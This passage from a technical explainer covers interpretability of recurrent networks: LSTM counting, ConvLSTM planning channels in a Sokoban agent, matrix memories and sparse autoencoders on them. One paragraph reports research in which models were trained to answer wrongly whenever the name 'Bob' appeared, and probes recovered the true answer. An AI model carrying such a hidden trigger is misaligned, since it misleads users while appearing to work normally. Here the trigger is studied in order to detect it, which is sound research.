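The hidden value is nearly the same for all large counts, but the output layer only has to detect when the count has returned to 0. If the input stops and the cell keeps its value, every count is a fixed point, like the points on the sentiment line. While the network reads a's, the cell has no fixed point because its value rises at every step.

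A GRU's state cannot grow like this, because it always stays between -1 and 1. A unit that starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 with each a reaches 1 after 100 a's. It could instead halve its distance from 1 each time, giving 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, but in standard 32-bit arithmetic its value rounds to exactly 1 after 25 a's. Rounding eventually limits an LSTM too, but a count in steps of 1 stays exact up to about 16.8 million.

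*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) makes this argument formally. With limited precision, a GRU is equivalent to a finite automaton, while an LSTM can behave like a machine with several counters. In the paper's experiments, the trained LSTM used particular cells to count, and the GRU did not. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) also explains that no finite-state machine can express an LSTM's update in general. An automaton extracted from an LSTM that counts can therefore be correct only up to some limit.

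Training also has to set the gates very precisely. With a forget gate of 0.999 instead of 1, the cell would reach 95.2 after 100 a's and end at -9.1 after 100 b's, so a value of 0 would no longer mark the end of the string. A cell that only needs a rough count, like the one Karpathy and colleagues found tracking position within a line, can tolerate more leakage.

*Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) also reports that GRUs count less well than LSTMs, and suggests that this helps explain why LSTMs do better on language tasks. In Madsen's comparison, however, the GRU did slightly better.

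## What changes when the memory is a grid or a matrix?

Unlike image networks, the LSTMs in the earlier sections are recurrent and store their memory as a list of numbers in arbitrary order. Two other kinds of recurrent network help to separate the effects of these two differences. A ConvLSTM arranges its memory as a grid that matches the input. Many recent recurrent language models store theirs as a matrix, whose rows and columns don't correspond to positions in an image.

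### An LSTM with a map for each channel

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Convolutional LSTM Network*, introduced the ConvLSTM to predict rainfall a few hours ahead from radar maps. An ordinary LSTM reads each map as one long list, so nothing in its design reflects which points are neighbours. A ConvLSTM keeps the rows and columns in its inputs, gates and states, and replaces the weight multiplications with convolutions. Its input gate, for example, is

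$$i_t = \sigma(W_i * X_t + U_i * H_{t-1} + b_i)$$

The symbol $*$ stands for convolution, and the capital letters $X$ and $H$ show that the input and the hidden state are now grids. The other gates have the same form as $i_t$, each with its own filters, and the candidate uses tanh instead of $\sigma$. The rules for the cell state and the hidden state are the same as in an ordinary LSTM, applied separately to every number in the grid. The original design also has peephole connections. Shi and colleagues suggest picturing the states as "vectors standing on a spatial grid". Each channel has one memory cell on every square, and the cell's next value depends on the inputs and hidden values of nearby squares.

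The recurrent weights in a ConvLSTM are small grids with a spatial layout, and there are far fewer of them than in an ordinary LSTM of the same size. A memory with 32 channels on a 10-by-10 grid has 3,200 cells. In an ordinary LSTM of that size, each type of gate would have $3{,}200^2$ recurrent weights, over 10 million. A ConvLSTM with three-by-three filters has $32 \times 32 \times 9 = 9{,}216$ for each type of gate, because it uses the same filters on every square.

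Shi and colleagues compared an ordinary LSTM with a ConvLSTM on short videos of handwritten digits bouncing around a frame. When predicting the next ten frames, the ordinary LSTM had an error of 4,832 with 143 million weights, while a three-layer ConvLSTM had an error of 3,671 with 7.6 million. In a two-layer ConvLSTM, shrinking the recurrent filters from five-by-five to one-by-one raised the error from 3,734 to 4,783, even though larger input filters kept the number of weights similar. A one-by-one filter cannot move stored information to a neighbouring square of the grid, so the information cannot move with the digit.

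An ordinary LSTM is a ConvLSTM on a grid of one square. The symmetries from the second section still apply to a ConvLSTM's channels, so their order and signs are arbitrary. Each channel's values can be shown as a map over the grid, but researchers still have to work out what the map represents.

### Reading a plan from a game board

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied a network that plays this game using three ConvLSTM layers with 32 channels each. It runs all three layers three times before every move. The network learned by trial and error from rewards, without a built-in model of how moves change the board.

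The first studies used linear probes. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. A probe that read only the square's 32 cell values did nearly as well as one that read the surrounding three-by-three patch, so the network stores its plan for a square on the matching square of its memory. They then added the probes' weights to the cell state to steer the player onto a longer route in 200 specially designed levels, and to make it push a box along a longer route in another 200. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90% to 99% of cases for the player's route and 56% to 81% for the box's route. Random probes of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% and 4% to 32% of cases, respectively.

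Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They also explained why the player sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, even though every step carries a small penalty. The circles apparently give the network time to finish its plan. The plan that the probe reads improves faster during these circles than at other times, and giving the network six extra steps of computation at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.

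In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues showed that the plan is visible without a probe. They laid each of the 96 hidden-state channels over the board and compared it with what the player did later.

| Group | Channels | What a strong value on a square means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction |
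| Agent movement | 10 | The player will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The player's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Usually a target, sometimes a box or the player |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Many of their maps were shifted by a square or two from the board, so the researchers measured and corrected each shift before drawing the channel.

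The labels also vary in how well they fit. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel from 17 features of the current board and the player's future moves. The average correlation was 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.48 for combined paths and 0.40 for channels without a label. The figures for combined-path and unlabelled channels are close, so some unlabelled channels may also hold parts of the plan.

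A map of the board doesn't show when each move will happen, which causes a problem when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this with separate channels for moves within about ten steps and for moves 10 to 50 steps away. A long-term channel holds the second box's move until the first box has passed, and then the move transfers to the matching short-term channel.

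### Does the network follow the plan?

To test whether the network depends on the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues set a channel's previous hidden values to 0 before each update, so the network had to recompute the channel from the current board and the other channels. This removes the channel's memory but is less disruptive than holding the channel at 0, because short-term information can return.

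| Channels without memory | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The second row shows that the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The other channels still contribute, which fits the doubts about their labels.

The researchers also edited channels to make the player take a different action. They compared their results with those of the 2024 probes.

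| What they edited | Success by channel | Success by probe |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

The channels are clearly better than the probe for agent movement, but not for box movement, where the margins of error overlap. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Agent-movement edits often fail because the agent-movement channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

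For both box-movement figures, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, so neither figure means that a researcher can force any chosen push. Averaged over directions, the box probe succeeded only 49.3% of the time. The network seemed to resist pushes that would obviously trap a box.

This network relies less on its cell state than the LSTMs in earlier sections do. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every move, the solve rate fell by 21%, but doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve anything. The plan therefore persists mostly because the recurrent filters rewrite it at every step, whereas the hand-set quotation cell kept its content because its forget gate stayed open. Bush and colleagues could still find the plan in the cell state of their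 own network, and in Taufeeque and colleagues' network the cell and hidden states look alike.

### How filters extend, stop and prune a plan

The recurrent filters connect maps of the same board, so researchers such as Taufeeque and colleagues can read them as instructions for moving activity from square to square.

1. Filters that read the board activate a few squares next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
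2. Other filters extend these fragments by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In a channel for moves to the right, for example, a forward filter copies activity one square to the right. Weaker filters pass activity to a channel for another direction, so the plan turns mainly when it cannot go straight.
3. Negative contributions at walls, boxes and targets stop the extension.
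4. If a path runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the path through the same filters and erases it. Another route can then take over.
5. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, until only the strongest remains.

To test the fourth step, the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, and the plan then went straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change kept the neighbouring part of a plan from weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower partly because the fifth step also uses negative values. When the researchers removed the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active.

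These results revise an earlier conclusion. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no mechanism for comparing plans and inferred, with low confidence, that there was none. The competition between directions is such a mechanism, but it doesn't measure which plan is best. The researchers gave the network two half-finished routes, 13 and 7 squares long, that each needed two more squares to reach the target. It chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network usually prefers short routes only because they connect first.

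The filters also explain why the network fails on large boards. It trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger ones its plan fades after 10 to 15 squares. If, for example, each one-square extension of the plan passes on 0.8 of the activity, 0.11 is left after ten squares. Multiplying all the weights by 1.2 raises the fraction passed on to 0.96, which leaves 0.66 after ten squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 1.12, so the activity grows with each step.

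Taufeeque and colleagues got the real network to solve a 40-by-40 board by scaling up its recurrent weights. They also replaced its output layer, which accepts only 10-by-10 boards, with a probe. The main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows a run at 1.4 in which the plan got stuck in a loop. As in the invented example, too large a factor makes the activity unstable.

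Four more networks with different random seeds also had short-term and long-term path channels and filters that extend them, and most had the competition between directions. It is still unclear why the player sometimes switches between boxes to save steps, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change the plan. The study also covers only one game, and its rules are the same on every square, which suits convolution unusually well.

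### A matrix that stores pairs

Many current language models also have a recurrent memory, but store it as a matrix. Most are hybrids, where some layers have this kind of memory and others use attention, which keeps a separate record of every earlier token. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, list Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H as examples.

*xLSTM* (2024) extends the LSTM by enlarging the memory cell from a single number to a matrix. The forget gate scales the old matrix, the input gate scales what the network adds, and the output gate scales what the network reads from memory.

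For every token, the network computes three vectors: a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$. It writes the outer product $k v^\top$, a table whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is $k_a v_b$. To read from the matrix $S$, it computes $S^\top q$. Suppose the first token has the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 5), and the second has the key (0, 1) and the value (3, 1). The sum of the two writes is

$$
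S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 5 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

A later token with the query (1, 0) reads (2, 5), and one with the query (0, 1) reads (3, 1). If two keys are similar, a query for one also returns part of the other's value.

Plain addition goes wrong when a key comes up again. Writing the value (4, 4) under the key (1, 0) would change the first row to (6, 9), a mixture of old and new. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) avoids this with the Gated DeltaNet update:

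$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t\, k_t k_t^\top)\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t v_t^\top$$

The number $\alpha_t$ is a forget gate for the whole matrix, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The part in brackets erases what the memory holds under the current key before the last term writes the new value. For a key of length 1, $\beta_t$ sets how much of the old value to replace. With $\alpha_t = \beta_t = 1$, the first row becomes (4, 4) and the second stays the same. With $\beta_t = 0.5$, the first row becomes (3, 4.5), halfway between old and new.

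In this formula, $\beta_t$ controls both erasing and writing. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) controls them separately. In models without attention layers, this raised the average benchmark score from 52.1 to 53.1 with a memory of the same size.

### Why a picture of the matrix means little

A researcher can print such a matrix as a grid of coloured squares, but neighbouring squares have no special relation, as they do on a Sokoban board. The single entries are also less natural units than an LSTM's cells. If $Q$ is a rotation, replacing every key $k$ with $Qk$ and every query $q$ with $Qq$ turns $S$ into $QS$ and leaves every reading unchanged:

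$$(QS)^\top Qq = S^\top Q^\top Q q = S^\top q$$

The Gated DeltaNet update keeps this property, because $\alpha_t$ multiplies the whole matrix by one number. Rotating the example by 45 degrees changes the rows from (2, 5) and (3, 1) to (3.54, 4.24) and (0.71, -2.83), yet the rotated queries still return (2, 5) and (3, 1). In an LSTM, the gates rule out such rotations because they scale each cell separately. (The layers that compute the keys and queries may still favour certain axes, but the memory's own update doesn't.)

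The natural unit of this memory is the single write. In *xLSTM*'s matrix cells, the gates do not depend on the previous hidden state, so the weighted sum from the section on gates carries over with outer products in place of candidate values. Apart from a normalising factor, a query reads

$$S_t^\top q_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j^t\, (k_j^\top q_t)\, v_j$$

where $w_j^t$ is the input gate at step $j$ times every later forget gate. How much of an old value the network retrieves depends both on how much has survived and on how well its key matches the query. The same stored content can therefore matter greatly to one token and not at all to the next.

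### Swapping writes for learned pieces

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which learns a collection of recurring pieces and approximates each state by adding up a few of them. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder the pieces are vectors, but here each is an outer product $a b^\top$, the same shape as a write, with $a$ acting as the key and $b$ as the value. Young trained it on states from Qwen3.5-0.8B as the model processed 5,000 passages from the web. In the part of the model that Young studied most closely, 316 of the 2,048 pieces were active on new text.

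To test a piece, Young replaced the model's own write with the piece at a position where the piece was active, then let the model continue. The table shows how far this shifted the model's next-token predictions, measured by the median KL divergence (0 if nothing changes).

| Layer | Learned piece | Write deleted | Random piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
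| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |

Replacing the write with the learned piece kept the output closer to the original than deleting the write did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. But deletion is a weak baseline, and in layers 1 and 17 the replacement still changed the output more than two thirds as much as deletion did, so the learned piece was only a rough substitute for the write.

Young also tested whether pieces need to have the shape of a write during training. For comparison, Young used an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which treats the matrix as one long list, and then took the outer product closest to each of its pieces. In Qwen3.5-0.8B this worked equally well (91.4% against 91.3% at layer 9). In Mamba-2, a recurrent model with a simpler kind of write, training with the matching shape raised the rate from 76.3% to 82.9%. In RWKV-7, which is also recurrent, both methods were close to chance.

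A formula predicts how adding a small piece changes the score of a possible next token:

$$\Delta \approx \Big(\prod_s \alpha_s\Big)\,(a^\top q_t)\,(b^\top u)$$

The product covers all forget gates since the write, and $u$ holds the output weights for that token. For eight pieces in Qwen3.5-0.8B, the formula accounted for a median of 98% of the variation in the measured changes. It did much worse at predicting the effect of new writes designed to promote a chosen token. It got the direction of the change right in 84.6% of trials, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.16 with the size of the change.

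Larger edits had a strong effect, but only for one group of target words. Young wrote such a direction at three positions in a row, at three times the normal strength. For target words that the model had first ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share of continuations containing the word rose from 33.3% to 100%. This group made up 300 of the 1,200 trials. The edit never produced the target in the other 900, so the overall share was 25.0%.

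Several tests failed. With the same training recipe on Qwen3.5-4B, which is five times larger, the pieces beat deletion at only 48% of positions. The autoencoder's error was lower than on the small model, so poor approximation of the states doesn't explain this result. A good approximation of the whole memory apparently doesn't guarantee pieces that can replace single writes. The formula also failed on Qwen3.5-4B and Mamba-2, and the edits had no effect in Mamba-2. However, at another layer of a 4-billion-weight model, strengthening pieces active at sentence boundaries cut line breaks by a third, so the failure on larger models isn't complete.

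The instability of the pieces is harder to dismiss. When Young retrained the autoencoder with another random seed, fewer than 1% of the pieces had a close match. The language model and its memory were the same each time, so the difference came entirely from the autoencoder. The number of pieces that resembled a single write was fairly stable, but a label for a particular piece, such as "proper nouns", describes one run of the autoencoder as much as the model.

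### Do tools made for transformers work on recurrent models?

Most current interpretability methods come from work on transformers. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests three of them on Mamba and RWKV, two families of recurrent language models without attention.

The first was steering, which adds the average difference between two kinds of example to a model's internal vectors. Steering worked, but its effect on several behaviours was smaller than in transformers of similar size. The second, the tuned lens, translates the vectors in a middle layer into a prediction of the next token. As in transformers, the predictions improved from layer to layer. For the third, the researchers trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes fitted to prompts that had "Alice" in place of "Bob" could still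 recover the correct answer when the model gave the wrong one.

These methods mostly work on the vectors that one layer passes to the next. Recurrent models and transformers both have these vectors, so the methods' success is weak evidence about the recurrent memory. The exception is a variant that Paulo and colleagues call state steering, which adds the difference to the memory. A single edit just before the model's reply made RWKV write a story in French. Steering the state and the vectors together changed behaviour slightly more than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two effects, probably because changing the vectors already alters the state.

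Nagaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared features that sparse autoencoders had found in a small Mamba model and a small transformer. For each Mamba feature, they looked for the transformer feature that was active on the most similar set of tokens. They measured the overlap as the number of tokens on which both were active, divided by the number on which at least one was. They classified 99.98% of the Mamba features as aligned.

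That figure depends on a cut-off of 0.35, which the researchers chose after seeing the scores. The highest overlap was only 0.41, so even the best-matched pair disagreed on most of the tokens where either was active. The researchers also gave no chance baseline, and two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens would overlap by 0.33. The result is weak evidence that the two models learn the same concepts, and it again concerns the vectors between layers.

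*Understanding AI from the Inside* says that studies of transformers have not addressed how recurrent states store and update information. Work on number cells and line attractors partly answers this question for LSTMs, but the matrix models are much larger and their memory has no fixed cells to watch.

### What does the shape of the memory explain?

| Memory | Natural unit to inspect | What remains arbitrary |
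|---|---|---|
| List (LSTM) | One cell | Order and signs of the cells |
| Grid (ConvLSTM) | One channel, as a map | Order and signs of the channels |
| Matrix | One write | The axes of the keys |

The Sokoban network's plan can be drawn on the board, even though the network is recurrent, because its input has a spatial layout and its filters preserve that layout in the memory. Arranging numbers in rows and columns, as the matrix models do, is not enough to produce such a picture. The shape of the memory thus largely determines how to display it and what to edit.

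A memory's shape does not determine what it holds. All 96 Sokoban channels are laid out as maps of the board, but 21 of them still have no label, and the researchers identified the others by comparing them with the player's later moves. Zeng and colleagues show more directly that memories of different kinds can do the same job. They gave hybrid models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", then asked about one of them.

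One experiment on Qwen3.5-9B used two prompts with the same list but different questions. Just before the last token, the matrix states of one block of three layers were copied from the first prompt into the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. Copying the states of two earlier blocks had no effect. The copied matrices evidently stored which word the question was about, and the next attention layer used this to find the answer in the list.

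Removing the block did not reveal its role, as with the LSTM's spare copies of grammatical number. Accuracy stayed at 100% because later layers made up for the loss. In Qwen3.5-27B, the same information was spread over several blocks, and the researchers had to transplant all of them to redirect the answer.

They also moved the block between models. Granite-4.0-H was trained independently of Qwen3.5 and uses Mamba-2, whose update rule differs from Gated DeltaNet's. In the 7-billion-weight version, removing the two blocks that do this job cut accuracy to 0%. Putting the block from Qwen3.5-9B in both places, with linear maps to translate between the models, restored accuracy to 94%, whereas a linear map alone reached only 14%. The reverse swap worked poorly, with 46% accuracy compared with 35% without the block and 75% for the intact model under the same conditions. In at least one direction,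 then, a block from one model could determine what the other retrieved from memory, even though the two store and update their memories differently.
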